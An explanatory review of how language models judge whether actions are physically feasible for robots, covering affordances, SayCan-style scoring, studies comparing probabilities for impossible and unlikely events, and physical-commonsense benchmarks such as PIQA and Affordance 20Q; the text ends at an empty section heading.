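# Textual plausibility and physical feasibility in language-model judgments of actions

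## What separates a plausible action from a feasible one?

Textual plausibility and physical feasibility often go together, but not always. Textual plausibility is how sensible or expected the description of an action is as text. Physical feasibility is whether a particular agent can carry out the action, given its body, its skills and the current state of the world. For example, "Wipe up the spill with a sponge" is plausible in any kitchen, but feasible only for an agent with a sponge in reach and something to hold it with.

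Engineers ran into the difference between plausible and feasible actions when they connected language models to robots. A robot that has to clean a kitchen needs the job broken into small steps, and language models produce such steps fluently because people have written a great deal about cleaning kitchens. Engineers also use the models to judge which next step is most sensible or whether the robot has just done what somebody asked. In *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022) give the example of a kitchen robot and a spilled drink. A language model may suggest using a vacuum cleaner, which doesn't help if the room has no vacuum cleaner or the robot can't operate one.

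In *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) describe an autonomous robot as working in a loop of seeing, thinking and acting. Sensors collect data about the surroundings, software estimates the current state and chooses an action, and motors carry it out, which changes what the sensors detect next. A language model that proposes steps is part of the thinking stage, but whether a step works depends on the whole loop.

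### What a language model's probability measures

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, define a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. Given "so long and thanks for", the model in their example assigns a probability of 0.44 to "all" and 0.33 to "the", while "of" gets very little. (Strictly, the models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) The probability of a whole text is the product of these predictions:

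p(w₁, …, wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

The numbers come from training. In the longest stage, pretraining, the model predicts billions of words of web text one at a time, and after each miss the training program adjusts the network to make the correct word more probable. Developers then train the model further on instructions with good responses, on pairs of responses of which people preferred one, and on problems with checkable answers. This training can teach a model a lot about jars, sponges and vacuum cleaners, but not which robot is standing in which kitchen.

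What, then, does a high probability mean? Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, take the probability of a string of words apart. Write m for the message behind the string s, and g for whether the speaker put that message into words correctly (1) or with an error (0). Then

P(s) = Σ P(s | m, g) × P(g | m) × P(m)

with the sum running over all messages and both values of g. The last factor, P(m), is the probability that somebody wants to express this message in the first place. "He went to the store" is more probable than "Cordelia went to the store", and nobody would conclude that people named Cordelia have trouble reaching stores. Hu and colleagues care about grammar, but the same factor does the damage when the string describes an action. It measures how often people have reason to mention a thing, which is a different matter from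 how often the thing happens or who is able to do it.

*The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026), a thesis, gives two examples that compare how plausible something is with how often people write about it. "Using a fork" is both more plausible and more common in print than "eating a fork". "A person breathing" is more plausible than "a person dying", but people write about dying far more because breathing is too obvious to mention. Researchers call this mismatch between text and the world reporting bias. Because of it, the probability a model assigns to a phrase is only a rough measure even of plausibility, which most researchers measure by asking people for ratings.

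Impossible events, such as eating a fork, are easier to account for because they almost never appear in text, as *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) points out. But many actions that a robot cannot perform are ordinary for people and therefore common in text. For example, the phrase "open the jar" is common because people open jars every day, but a robot with one arm may be unable to open one.

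Robotics researchers call the missing connection "grounding." *A Survey of Robotic Language Grounding* (Cohen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) follows Stevan Harnad's 1990 work in defining the symbol grounding problem as that of building a mapping from words to sensing and movement in the physical world.

### Affordances

In *The Theory of Affordances*, a chapter of a 1979 book on visual perception, the American psychologist James Gibson defined the affordances of an environment as what it offers an animal, for good or ill. Affordances depend on the fit between the animal's body and its surroundings. A surface that is flat, level, rigid and about knee-high affords sitting, but knee height varies, so a child may have to climb a ledge that an adult can sit on. Similarly, the surface of a pond can support a water bug but not a horse.

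Gibson's example of grasping applies directly to robots. An animal can grasp an object only if the object has two opposite surfaces closer together than the span of the animal's hand. A person can grasp a five-inch cube but not a ten-inch one. Whether a cube is graspable therefore depends on the size of both the cube and the hand. Gibson refused to call affordances either objective or subjective because they are facts about an environment and an animal taken together.

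Affordances are also facts that an observer can get wrong. Gibson describes an adult who mistakes a closed glass door for an open doorway and walks into it. *Affordances in Robotic Tasks* (2020), a survey, reports three labels from the researcher William Gaver: a perceptible affordance is one the agent can detect and act on, a hidden affordance exists but isn't evident, and a false affordance seems to exist but has no real function, like a placebo button. A step that reads well but that the robot cannot perform is much like a false affordance, except that the false appearance comes from the wording.

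Roboticists have tried to make the idea of an affordance precise enough to program. *Building Affordance Relations for Robotic Agents* (2021), another survey, credits Şahin and colleagues (2007) with the first version that takes the agent's perspective. They wrote an affordance as the relation (effect, (entity, behaviour)), meaning that when the agent applies the behaviour to the entity, the effect follows. For a jar, that might be (lid comes off, (jar, grip and twist)). Since the behaviour belongs to the agent, a different robot may need a different relation for the same jar, or have none.

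Gibson held that an affordance does not change with the observer's needs, so a postbox affords posting letters even to someone with nothing to post. An engineer about to move a robot, however, needs to know whether it can perform an action now, from its current position and with the skills it has. Physical feasibility includes those conditions.

### Five ways to fail at a jar

A request to open a jar of jam is highly plausible, but it can still be infeasible in at least five ways for a robot with one arm and a two-fingered gripper.

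A plausible action is infeasible if the object it requires, such as a jar or a vacuum cleaner, is not in the room.

An action may be physically impossible for any agent. Suppose a plan includes the step "lift the lid straight off". People often remove lids this way, but this lid is screwed onto a glass jar. While the threads are engaged, no agent, however strong, can pull it straight up without breaking something.

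The robot's body may be unable to perform the action. Unscrewing a lid requires twisting the lid one way and the glass the other, which people do with two hands. If the robot grips the lid with its one arm and turns, the jar turns too. The lid may also be too wide. If the robot's fingers open to eight centimetres and the lid measures nine, the robot can't grasp it, just as a person can't grasp Gibson's ten-inch cube with one hand. A robot with two arms and wider grippers could open the same jar. Perhaps the first robot could too if somebody clamped the jar and replaced the lid with a narrower one, so a limit that seems to belong to the body can depend partly on the surroundings.

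Even if the robot has the clamp and the narrow lid, the current state of the world can still block the action. The gripper may be holding a sponge, the jar and its clamp may be behind a closed cupboard door, or the lid may already be off. Ahn and colleagues similarly observe that the right steps for fetching an apple change if no apple is in view or the robot is already holding one. The robot can often remove such obstacles with an earlier step, such as putting down the sponge or opening the door.

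Lastly, feasibility depends on how reliably the robot performs the skill, so it is a chance of success rather than a matter of yes or no. A skill is a short behaviour that engineers have trained a robot to perform and have named with a phrase such as "open the jar". A robot can have a skill with that name and still perform it poorly, even when the jar is there, the gripper is empty and the lid is the right size. If the fingers slip off the lid nine times in ten, the action is possible, but a sensible planner would still avoid it.

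These categories overlap. A missing jar is also a fact about the present state, and a weak grip can come from the motors or the training. The categories are still useful because each failure needs different evidence. A camera can show whether the jar is there and whether the gripper is full. The robot's specifications give the span of its fingers. Only a record of attempts can show how often the skill works. The screw thread is the only obstacle in the list that involves the kind of general knowledge people write down, so a judge with only text should do best there.

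### Reward, policy and value

Many robot skills come from reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by trial and error. Readers need three of its terms to follow what happens when a language model's judgment becomes part of the training.

A reward is a number that the agent receives as it acts, and training pushes the agent towards behaviour that collects more of it. For the jar, the natural choice is 1 if the lid comes off and 0 otherwise. A sensor, a person watching, or a program has to detect whether the lid came off. When measuring success directly is impractical, engineers substitute another score, called a proxy reward, and the agent learns to do whatever raises that score.

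A policy is a rule that maps an agent's observations to actions. A trained skill is a named policy.

A value function estimates how much reward an agent will receive from a given state onward if it follows a given policy. Gripping the lid brings no immediate reward, but a state in which the robot has a firm grip has a higher value than one in which it does not. When the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and the policy succeeds from some state with probability p, the expected reward is 1 × p + 0 × (1 − p) = p, so the state's value is the probability of success. Ahn and colleagues rely on this identity when they treat a value function as a measure of what the robot can do in a scene.

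The identity between value and probability of success holds only without discounting, the common practice of counting later rewards for less. If each step of delay reduces the value by a tenth, a certain success ten steps away has a value of about 0.35. A value function is also learned, so it can be wrong in states unlike those it was trained on. Within those limits, it captures what a sentence leaves out, because its estimates are specific to a robot, its policy and its current state. However, the value may be near zero either because the jar is missing or because the fingers would slip, and the number alone can't be used to tell which.

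### Getting a number out of a model

Three common methods turn a model's judgment into a number that a robot or training program can use. The number often lies between 0 and 1, so it is easy to mistake for a chance of success.

One way to measure an action's plausibility is to take the probability a language model gives to the phrase describing it. The engineer gives the model an instruction, say "I would like some jam", followed by a candidate step, and reads off the probability of each word. If "open", "the" and "jar" get 0.5, 0.8 and 0.6, the phrase scores their product, 0.24. The engineer compares the scores for every skill on the robot's list. Ahn and colleagues scored skills this way in their SayCan system, then multiplied each score by the robot's estimated chance of success. They imagine asking a model how a robot would bring an apple and being told that it could go to a nearby store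 and buy one. A fixed list of skills excludes such answers. It guarantees that the robot has a skill of that name, but not that the skill would work now.

Wording also adds a good deal of noise to phrase probabilities. Every extra word multiplies the score by a number no greater than one, so longer descriptions tend to score lower, and "pick up the colander" may score lower than "pick up the cup" because "colander" is a rare word. For grammar, Hu and colleagues argue that comparing two strings is informative when their messages are nearly the same, which is seldom true of two skills on a robot's list.

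Another way is to ask for a rating in words: "From 0 to 10, how likely is this robot to open the jar?" The model writes "7", and a program reads the digit. Jurafsky and Martin explain that models answer questions because answers are probable continuations of questions in their training text, and that later training on instructions strengthens this tendency. The 7 is therefore also predicted text. Asking still has advantages. The question can state that the robot has one arm and that its fingers open to eight centimetres, and a vision-language model, which takes images or video together with text, can also use a photograph of the counter.

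When asked "Can this robot do it?", a model may instead rate whether the action is sensible, in which case the rating measures plausibility rather than feasibility. Hu and colleagues note a similar weakness in the question "Is this sentence grammatical?", which tests not only grammar but also the model's ability to interpret the word "grammatical" and answer questions truthfully. They argue that this method leads researchers to underestimate what models have learned. With the robot question, the error may well be an overestimate.

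The remaining way compares a description with an observation. Language models represent words and sentences as embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that one can picture as points in space, with similar meanings close together. "Sweet" lies near "honey" and far from "soup". Developers have trained some models to place images in the same space as sentences, so that a picture lands near its caption. An engineer can then take a camera image with embedding u and the sentence "the jar is open" with embedding v, and compute the cosine of the angle between them:

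similarity(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

A result closer to 1 means a better match. This score comes during or after the robot's attempt at a step, whereas a phrase probability scores the step beforehand. That timing makes this score a natural candidate for a reward, and engineers can apply the same comparison to video, frame by frame. But the score measures resemblance, and a lid resting loosely on a jar looks the same as one screwed down. An arm turning the jar and lid together also looks, in most single frames, much like an arm opening the jar.

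## Do language-model probabilities separate the impossible from the unlikely?

If a robot chooses its next step by phrase probability, a low score for an odd but workable step may do no harm, as long as impossible steps score lower. In *Symbol Grounding and Meaning*, the psychologists Glenberg and Robertson (2000) tested whether people make this distinction by asking them to judge descriptions of unfamiliar situations. In one, Marissa forgot to bring her pillow on a camping trip, so she fills an old sweater with clothes, leaves or water. Clothes are the obvious choice, leaves are unusual but would work, and water would leak out. Participants reliably rated leaves as more sensible than water.

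Hardly anyone has read about sweaters full of leaves or water, so remembering similar sentences doesn't help much. Glenberg and Robertson compared people with two statistical models of the time, Latent Semantic Analysis and the Hyperspace Analogue to Language, which represent a word only by its relations to other words. They argued that such models cannot, even in principle, capture a new situation, because nothing ties their symbols to perception or action. Burgess (2000), who helped build the second model, disputed this in the same journal in *Theory and operational definitions in computational memory models*.

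More than twenty years later, Jones, Chang, Coulson and colleagues tested the same sentences on three neural language models, BERT (2018), RoBERTa (2019) and GPT-3 (2020), in *Distributional Semantics Still Can't Account for Affordances* (2022). BERT and RoBERTa did not consistently give the workable sentences a higher probability than the impossible ones. GPT-3 did on average, but Jones and colleagues calculated that it accounted for only a third of the effect that affordances had on people's ratings. *Embodied, Situated, and Grounded Intelligence* (2022), a workshop report, gives a similar example from this research, the question of whether Alice is more likely to fan the flames with a map or a rock.

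An average does not show how often a model gets an individual pair right, which matters for a robot because it has to choose one step at a time. Glenberg and Robertson also made sure that "leaves" and "water" were about equally related to the rest of the story, so that neither people nor models could use the topic as a clue, a control that sentences outside the laboratory lack.

### When the impossible word fits the topic

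Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025), in *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, tested language models on pairs of sentences that differ in one word, which makes the event either possible or impossible. The word that makes the event impossible can fit the topic better than the word that makes it possible. A model is correct on a pair if it gives the possible sentence the higher probability, so guessing would score about 0.5. Each English comparison used 154 pairs and each Mandarin comparison used 57, all adapted from earlier studies of human reading.

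The words vary in possibility, typicality (how likely the described event is to happen) and relatedness (how close the word is in meaning to the rest of the sentence). One English set begins "The cure for the disease was discovered by the" and ends with "doctor" (typical and related), "patient" (atypical but related), "guest" (atypical and unrelated), "medication" (impossible but related) or "stamp" (impossible and unrelated).

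Michaelov and colleagues tested base models, which have had only pretraining. They report 35 models, but their published English scores cover 40, from families including Llama 3, Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral. The largest has 14 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The table gives the lowest and highest accuracy among the models on each comparison.

| Possible word | Impossible word | English | Mandarin |
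|---|---|---|---|
| Typical, related ("doctor") | Unrelated ("stamp") | 0.955–1.000 | 0.776–0.983 |
| Typical, related ("doctor") | Related ("medication") | 0.858–0.981 | 0.655–0.897 |
| Atypical, related ("patient") | Unrelated ("stamp") | 0.871–0.987 | not tested |
| Atypical, related ("patient") | Related ("medication") | 0.690–0.794 | not tested |
| Atypical, unrelated ("guest") | Unrelated ("stamp") | 0.684–0.845 | 0.466–0.690 |
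| Atypical, unrelated ("guest") | Related ("medication") | 0.168–0.426 | 0.224–0.500 |

In the last row, every model scores below chance in English, and the best model in Mandarin only matches chance. Gemma 2 9B has the lowest English score. It assigns the impossible sentence a higher probability in about five out of six pairs, but it gets every pair right when the choice is between "doctor" and "stamp".

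Another of the English sets shows how this happens. "The car was given a parking ticket by the explorer" is unlikely but possible, while "the car was given a parking ticket by the brake" is impossible. The two sentences are identical up to the last word. Apart from the closing full stop, then, the comparison comes down to one ratio:

P(explorer | the car was given a parking ticket by the) / P(brake | the car was given a parking ticket by the)

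"Brake" is close in meaning to "car", which raises its probability. "Explorer" isn't, and explorers don't usually hand out parking tickets, so typicality doesn't help it much either. The main advantage of "explorer" is that only a person can give a ticket. A result below 0.5 means that this advantage is usually too small to outweigh the effect of being related to the topic.

The probabilities do contain some information about possibility. When "stamp" replaces "brake", neither word fits the topic, and English accuracy rises to between 0.684 and 0.845. But relatedness affects them more. Michaelov and colleagues checked this with a regression on the English pairs, using numerical measures of relatedness, typicality and word frequency. Each had a separate effect on accuracy. Frequency had the largest, and they suggest studying it further as a possible confound.

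Following the topic is usually a good way to predict words, since most words in a text belong to its topic, but it is a worse way to choose actions, because infeasible steps are often on topic too. For the one-armed robot with a jar of jam, "unscrew the lid" fits the request but can't be done, while "wedge the jar in a drawer" sounds odd but might be a useful first step. This example extrapolates from sentences about brakes and explorers, but it has the same combination of an impossible related option and a possible unrelated one.

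Neither larger models nor longer training solved the problem when Michaelov and colleagues tested Pythia, a family of models whose developers published copies saved throughout training. The researchers tested ten sizes, from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, each at twenty points in training. On the easier comparisons, the models improved with training and the larger ones generally finished with higher scores. The 12-billion-parameter model's score rose from 0.426 to 0.923 on pairs like "doctor" and "medication", but fell from 0.458 to 0.290 on pairs like "guest" and "medication", where the smallest model finished at 0.297. Newer models weren't consistently better either. On these harder pairs, the two Gemma 1 models scored 0.400 and 0.413, while the two Gemma 2 models scored 0.181 and 0.168.

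Michaelov and colleagues warn that more training data could make the effect worse. The Pythia scores support the weaker claim that increasing model size up to 12 billion parameters doesn't remove the effect. They don't show what happens in much larger models.

All the impossible sentences are animacy violations, in which a lifeless thing takes a role that needs a living one, such as a brake writing a parking ticket. These sentences are easy to construct, but few robots will receive a plan with this kind of error. A robot's plans fail because of screw threads, closed doors and narrow grippers. Animacy violations also invite figurative readings, although people rated the impossible versions as much less plausible in the study that supplied the English sentences. The experiment measures only the raw probabilities of base models, so it doesn't show how a model would answer if asked.

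### Why earlier results looked better

The 2022 paper *Event knowledge in large language models*, by Carina Kauf, Anna Ivanova and colleagues, had reported more favourable results. They tested five models, from BERT (2018) to MPT (2023), on 1,215 sentence pairs in three sets. In the main set, they swapped the two participants in an event, so both sentences contained the same words. "The teacher bought the laptop" became "The laptop bought the teacher", which is impossible, and "The nanny tutored the boy" became "The boy tutored the nanny", which is only unlikely.

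The models gave the sensible sentence the higher probability in 93 to 98% of pairs when the alternative was impossible, and in 74 to 84% when it was unlikely. Average human ratings were higher for the sensible sentence in 100% of the pairs with an impossible alternative and 95% of those with an unlikely one. Only one of the five models scored "The craftsman taught the trainee" above its reverse, though people found that pair quite clear.

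These results don't contradict those of Michaelov and colleagues, because the possible sentence in each of Kauf's impossible pairs is also typical. None of these pairs compares a strange but possible event with an impossible one. Swapping the participants also keeps the vocabulary the same, so the impossible sentence can't get a higher probability by containing a word that fits the topic better. The comparison is similar to that between "doctor" and "medication" or "stamp", on which the 2025 models also did well.

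The models' scores were much less useful when Kauf and colleagues looked beyond the matched pairs. If plausibility largely determined a sentence's probability, a sentence and its reversed version should get quite different scores. People's ratings of the two versions were negatively correlated or had no clear correlation, but the models' scores had a strong positive correlation, between 0.57 and 0.95, because both versions contained the same common or rare words. The models were also less consistent than people when synonyms were substituted. For pairs that mean nearly the same thing, such as "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The instructor purchased the computer", human ratings correlated at 0.90, while the models' scores correlated at between 0.27 and 0.56.

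Kauf and colleagues conclude that the raw probability of a description can't directly measure its plausibility. Good accuracy on sentences with identical words therefore does little to guarantee that a planner using phrase probabilities will put "pick up the sponge" and "open the drawer" in the right order.

### Cakes in freezers

Robots are more likely to meet physical impossibilities than laptops that buy teachers. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Shades of Zero*, wrote 70 sets of phrases that mostly turn on physical constraints. Each set has one beginning and four endings:

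- probable: baking a cake inside an oven
- improbable: baking a cake inside an airfryer
- impossible: baking a cake inside a freezer
- inconceivable: baking a cake inside a sigh

An impossible event breaks a law of nature but could happen in a story, whereas an inconceivable one makes no literal sense in any world. In the first experiment, 149 people sorted the phrases into the four categories, with "nonsense" as the label for the last. Their choices matched the intended category 96% of the time for probable events and 83% for inconceivable ones, but only 55% for improbable and 63% for impossible ones. In a second experiment, 50 people rated how likely each event was on a scale from 0 to 100. The average ratings were 92.2 for probable events, 45.6 for improbable, 5.0 for impossible and 4.2 for inconceivable ones. People therefore rated improbable events as much more likely than impossible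 ones, even though they sometimes disagreed about which category a phrase belonged in.

For language models, Hu, Sosa and Ullman measured surprisal, which is higher when a continuation is less expected. For a continuation c after a beginning p, it is

S(c | p) = −log P(c | p)

They averaged surprisal over the tokens in each continuation so that longer continuations weren't penalized. They tested three sizes of GPT-2 and two of Llama 3, from 124 million to 70 billion parameters. In all five models, average surprisal rose from probable to improbable to impossible to inconceivable continuations.

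Adjusted for how often each ending occurs in text, the step from improbable to impossible was 0.87 in the smallest GPT-2 and grew with each larger model, to 1.40 in Llama 3 70B. In a model that only counts word sequences, built from 2.6 trillion tokens of text, the step was 0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero, so the neural models must be doing more than counting phrases they have seen.

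This is good evidence that probabilities respond to physical impossibility, which the animacy violations couldn't show. It also suggests that model size helps with some distinctions. But a model can show a difference between averages without getting each pair right, and the phrases don't systematically pair an impossible word that fits the topic with a possible word that doesn't. For example, an airfryer and a freezer both belong in a kitchen. Hu, Sosa and Ullman also followed one model, OLMo-7B, through its training. The gap between improbable and impossible events, which is the most useful one for a robot, seemed to appear later than the gaps between the other neighbouring categories.

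Fiction also limits what probability can show. After "The wizard plucked a scale from his fire-breathing", the word "dragon" is extremely likely, even though dragons don't exist. Hu, Sosa and Ullman avoid most such cases by starting with everyday activities, but the training text contains many stories and metaphors.

### What the network represents

A model's probability for a word depends on the topic, the style and how common the word is, as well as whether the event could happen. The model's internal states might still represent possibility separately before these factors are combined into one number. Kauf and colleagues found early signs of this when they trained simple classifiers on their models' internal states. The classifiers could tell plausible from implausible sentences, although one trained on impossible events did worse on merely unlikely ones.

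Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Is This Just Fantasy?*, took this further. As a network reads a sentence, each layer produces its own embedding. Lepori and colleagues took pairs of phrases from *Shades of Zero*, such as a probable and an impossible one, and recorded these embeddings at the final full stop. Write r₊ for the embedding from the first phrase and r₋ for the one from the second. Subtracting one from the other and averaging over all the pairs gives a direction inside the network:

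v = average of (r₊ − r₋)

They call this a modal difference vector. To classify a new pair, they compute r · v for each sentence and label the one with the higher value as more probable or possible. They made a separate vector for each pair of categories, then tested the vectors on three other collections of sentences.

In models with at least 2 billion parameters, the vectors matched or beat sentence probability on every distinction tested. They worked even on the kind of pair that the models of Michaelov and colleagues failed on, such as research "funded by the traveler" or "funded by the microscope", where the probabilities were systematically misleading. In smaller models the results were mixed.

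Lepori and colleagues class animacy violations as inconceivable rather than impossible, and models learn to separate inconceivable events first, both in training and as they get larger. The parking-ticket result is therefore more worrying for anyone who relies on probabilities, because it shows that relatedness can override even the coarsest of these distinctions.

Gemma 2 9B, which scored lowest on the hardest English pairs, also illustrates the difference between a model's internal vectors and the probabilities it assigns to sentences. Lepori and colleagues used each to predict what share of people would call an event possible. Nearly everyone accepts that someone could clean a road, but only 5% accept that someone could clean a cloud. The prediction based on the vectors was 0.94 for the road and 0.09 for the cloud, while the one based on sentence probability was 0.62 and 0.57. For staying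 awake for five years, which 5% of people called possible, the vector-based prediction was less accurate, at 0.25, but still closer than the 0.60 based on sentence probability.

So a model can represent the distinction while its output probabilities blur it. But researchers needed labelled examples to find the vectors and human answers to turn them into predictions, so an engineer can't tell what is possible from the model alone. On the traveller and microscope pairs, a simpler method based on the main directions of variation inside the network also did well, so it is less certain that the modal vectors are special there.

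Researchers may also find a direction that the network does not use. Lepori and colleagues have preliminary evidence on this from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B. When they added a vector to the network's internal state during writing, the continuations changed roughly as intended. Gemma normally completed "Someone fed the child with a" with a spoon or a bottle of milk. It produced a video game and a snake when pushed towards the impossible, and a smile when pushed towards the inconceivable.

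### Asking instead of scoring

An engineer may be able to avoid looking inside the network by asking an instruction-tuned model, one trained further after pretraining, "Could a brake give a car a parking ticket?" The competing words are then "yes" and "no". Neither is more closely associated with cars, so the association that favoured "brake" over "explorer" no longer directly favours the wrong answer. If the network already represents possibility, the question also makes that information relevant to its output. It would be surprising if a current chat assistant answered this question incorrectly.

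Little of the evidence above bears on whether asking is better in general. Kauf and colleagues left out models with further training because they wanted to know what word prediction alone teaches. Michaelov and colleagues used only base models because they were interested in the knowledge a model uses when it predicts, rather than its ability to answer questions. A fair comparison would test one model on the same 154 pairs before and after instruction tuning. It would also need physical cases with the same conflict between topic and possibility, because a model could get every parking-ticket case right and still wrongly judge that someone could unscrew a jar with one hand.

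## What do physical-commonsense tests measure?

Sentence-probability tests involve little handling of objects, which is most of what a household robot does. Researchers call everyday knowledge of how objects behave and what people can do with them physical commonsense. The best-known test of it is *PIQA*, short for Physical Interaction: Question Answering (Bisk, Zellers and colleagues, 2019). Each question gives a goal and two written solutions, and the model has to pick the right one. For example, to separate egg whites from the yolk using a water bottle, the right solution is to squeeze the bottle, press it against the yolk and release it, which creates suction. The wrong one is to press the bottle against the yolk and keep pushing.

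Paid annotators wrote the items after looking at a page from Instructables, a do-it-yourself website. Without such a page, people mostly thought of forks and hammers. Each item has a goal, a solution and a "trick", which is a wrong solution that sounds reasonable. In about 60% of the items, the two solutions differ by only one or two words, so the topic rarely reveals which one is correct. The researchers dropped items on which other annotators disagreed and items that simple classifiers could solve from features of the text.

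Bisk and colleagues trained three models on about 16,000 of these items and tested them on about 3,000 others. RoBERTa did best, with 77.1% accuracy against 50% for guessing. People scored 94.9% by majority vote on a separate set of items. RoBERTa was right on 90% of the items whose solutions differed by the word "spoon", but on only 75% of those that differed by "water", which has far more uses. It was close to guessing when the solutions differed by "before" and "after" or "top" and "bottom".

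Models have since closed most of this gap. *Olmo 3* (2025), a technical report on a family of open models, gives PIQA scores for several base models. The best, Qwen 2.5 32B, reached 93.3%. In *Olmo Hybrid* (2026), the best small models reached about 90%. However, *Think Twice* (2026) reports only 76 to 82% for small base models from some of the same families, so a PIQA score is hard to interpret without knowing how the test was set up. A tester can ask the model to choose between the two solutions, or compare the probabilities the model assigns to them, which also depend on word frequency and relatedness.

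*Global PIQA* (2025), a successor to PIQA, covers 141 language varieties and includes questions that aren't strictly about physics. It reports results for closed models from 2026, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1. Some of the closed models average over 90% across languages. One part of the test has the same 103 questions translated into 131 language varieties. On these, the open model Gemma 4 31B scored 91.0% in languages with a lot of text and other data available and 75.0% in languages with little. Since only the language changes, a good part of the score must depend on how well a model reads it.

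### What a correct choice proves

A correct answer on PIQA shows that the model picked which of two written solutions would work better for a person. The items don't mention this person, but someone has to carry out the solution, for example by squeezing a bottle, holding it in place and letting go at the right moment. The annotators could assume that the person had hands able to do this.

Bisk and colleagues acknowledge that in some items both answers may work and one is merely more convenient. For example, one item gives two ways to set all the clocks in a house accurately. In the first, somebody stands at a solar clock and yells out the time while another person adjusts the indoor clocks. The second is to buy digital clocks. Choosing the digital clocks shows good sense about households, but it doesn't require a model to rule out an infeasible action.

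PIQA also tests only relative judgment, since every item includes a correct solution to choose. A robot's candidate steps may all be unworkable, so a planner needs to judge whether to attempt even the best one.

Sanli, Tezcan and colleagues (2025) found in *PhysVidBench* that written solutions also leave out a lot of physical detail. They turned 383 PIQA solutions into prompts for video generators. One model captioned each video, and another used the captions to answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether a required effect occurred. The best of 12 generators passed 36.2% of these checks on average. In one video of the egg trick, the yolk never enters the bottle. Video generators are different systems from the language models that do well on PIQA, so this isn't evidence that the language models have misunderstood the trick. But an agent that has to produce the event must get right many details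 the sentence doesn't mention, such as how hard to squeeze.

Bisk and colleagues anticipated that models might one day match people on PIQA after heavy training on similar material. They wrote that this would miss the point, because they think physical commonsense should come from interacting with the world.

### Object properties and infeasible proposals

Other researchers tested knowledge of objects more directly. *PROST* (2021), by Stéphane Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues, contains 18,736 multiple-choice questions built from templates. They cover ten concepts, including mass, height and whether an object is stackable, graspable or breakable. Models did poorly on these questions for years. In *TEXT2AFFORD* (2024), Sayantan Adak and colleagues report that a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters got 36% of them right, compared with 25% for guessing among four options. Training it further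 on their own affordance data raised this to 42%.

NEWTON, a 2023 test by Yi Ru Wang, Jiafei Duan and colleagues, covered attributes such as stiffness and brittleness. Models did fairly well on everyday scenarios but agreed with people less consistently about the attributes of single objects. MacGyver, a 2024 problem set by Yufei Tian and colleagues, requires models to solve practical problems by using ordinary objects in unusual ways. The models of the time often proposed physically infeasible actions. Of the tests in this group, MacGyver is the closest to robot planning, because the model has to write its own solution instead of choosing from a list that is guaranteed to include a workable one.

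Newer models still make mistakes when a question leaves a physical constraint unstated. In *BrainBench* (2026), a set of trick questions in twenty or so categories, the category for such questions tied for hardest, with an average accuracy of 40%. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, at 73%. The individual scores are all close to multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests that each category has few questions, so the ranking of models within a category is not very reliable.

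### Guessing a use without the object's name

PIQA, PROST and NEWTON all give the model an object's name or description. Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *AFFORDANCE 20Q* that a model reading the word "knife" can recall the familiar pairing of knives with cutting and answer that the object cuts, without considering whether this one has a sharp, rigid edge. Recall is enough for ordinary kitchen tasks but helps less with an unfamiliar object or an unusual use, such as stuffing a sweater with leaves to make a pillow.

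To make recall harder, Jiang and colleagues turned the test into a game of 20 Questions. The model gets eight possible uses for a hidden object, one of which is correct. It can ask up to 20 yes-or-no questions about the object's material, shape, size and surface, and then has to name the use. Another language model, Qwen3-14B, answers the questions from a description of the object and rejects any about what the object is or what it is for. Qwen3-14B's answers matched human labels on 93.4% of 300 sampled questions, but only 84.8% for questions about size.

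The full test has 1,009 games with 454 objects and 59 uses. Jiang and colleagues left out uses that depend on hidden machinery, such as heating food in a microwave, because no question about shape or material could reveal them. They tested 15 models and had five people play 30% of the games. They also wrote three comparison programs that rely on a table of ten representative objects for each use.

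| Player | Games won | Average turns per win |
|---|---|---|
| Program that knows the answer and picks the best questions for it | 100% | 2.5 |
| People | 64.2% | 10.7 |
| Program that picks the questions that narrow the list fastest | 51.2% | 4.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45.9% | 18.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 41.4% | 17.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 41.3% | 16.9 |
| GPT-5 | 35.5% | 14.5 |
| Program that asks the same 20 questions every time | 24.8% | 20.0 |
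| Eight open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters | 14.9–27.4% | 8.6–18.6 |

Random guessing would win 12.5% of games. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored about 18 points below people. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro date from 2025 and newer versions have since come out, so the current gap may be smaller.

In one game, the hidden object is a knife and the correct use is "pierce through". The model may ask whether the object is made of metal or has a sharp edge, but not whether it is a tool or is used for cutting. It has to work out from the answers that an object with, for example, a tapered metal part can pierce. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had enough evidence after three questions but used up all its turns before giving the right answer. MiniMax-M2.5 had enough evidence after five and still guessed wrong.

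Jiang and colleagues measured how much each question helped with a quantity called information gain. For each use a, they counted how many of its ten representative objects were still consistent with all the answers up to turn t. Call this count nₜ(a). Dividing it by the total for all eight uses gives a probability:

bₜ(a) = nₜ(a) / Σ nₜ(a′)

The information gain of a turn is the distance between the probabilities before and after it, measured in bits:

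IGₜ = Σ bₜ(a) × log₂( bₜ(a) / bₜ₋₁(a) )

At the start, all ten objects remain for each of the eight uses, so each use has a probability of 1/8. Suppose the model's first question is whether the object is made of metal, and the answer "yes" leaves five objects for each of four uses and none for the other four. The four remaining uses now have a probability of 1/4 each, so the gain is 4 × 1/4 × log₂(2) = 1 bit. If the next question is whether the surface is smooth, and the answer removes two of the five objects from each remaining use, the probabilities stay at 1/4 and the gain is zero.

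The models' questions were useful for about five turns, usually starting with the material and then moving on to shape. After that, information gain fell towards zero, although the models kept asking. But information gain is a flawed measure of good questioning, because it measures how far the probabilities moved, even when they moved towards the wrong use. For example, the program that narrows the list fastest often settles on a wrong answer.

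### Poor questions or poor physics?

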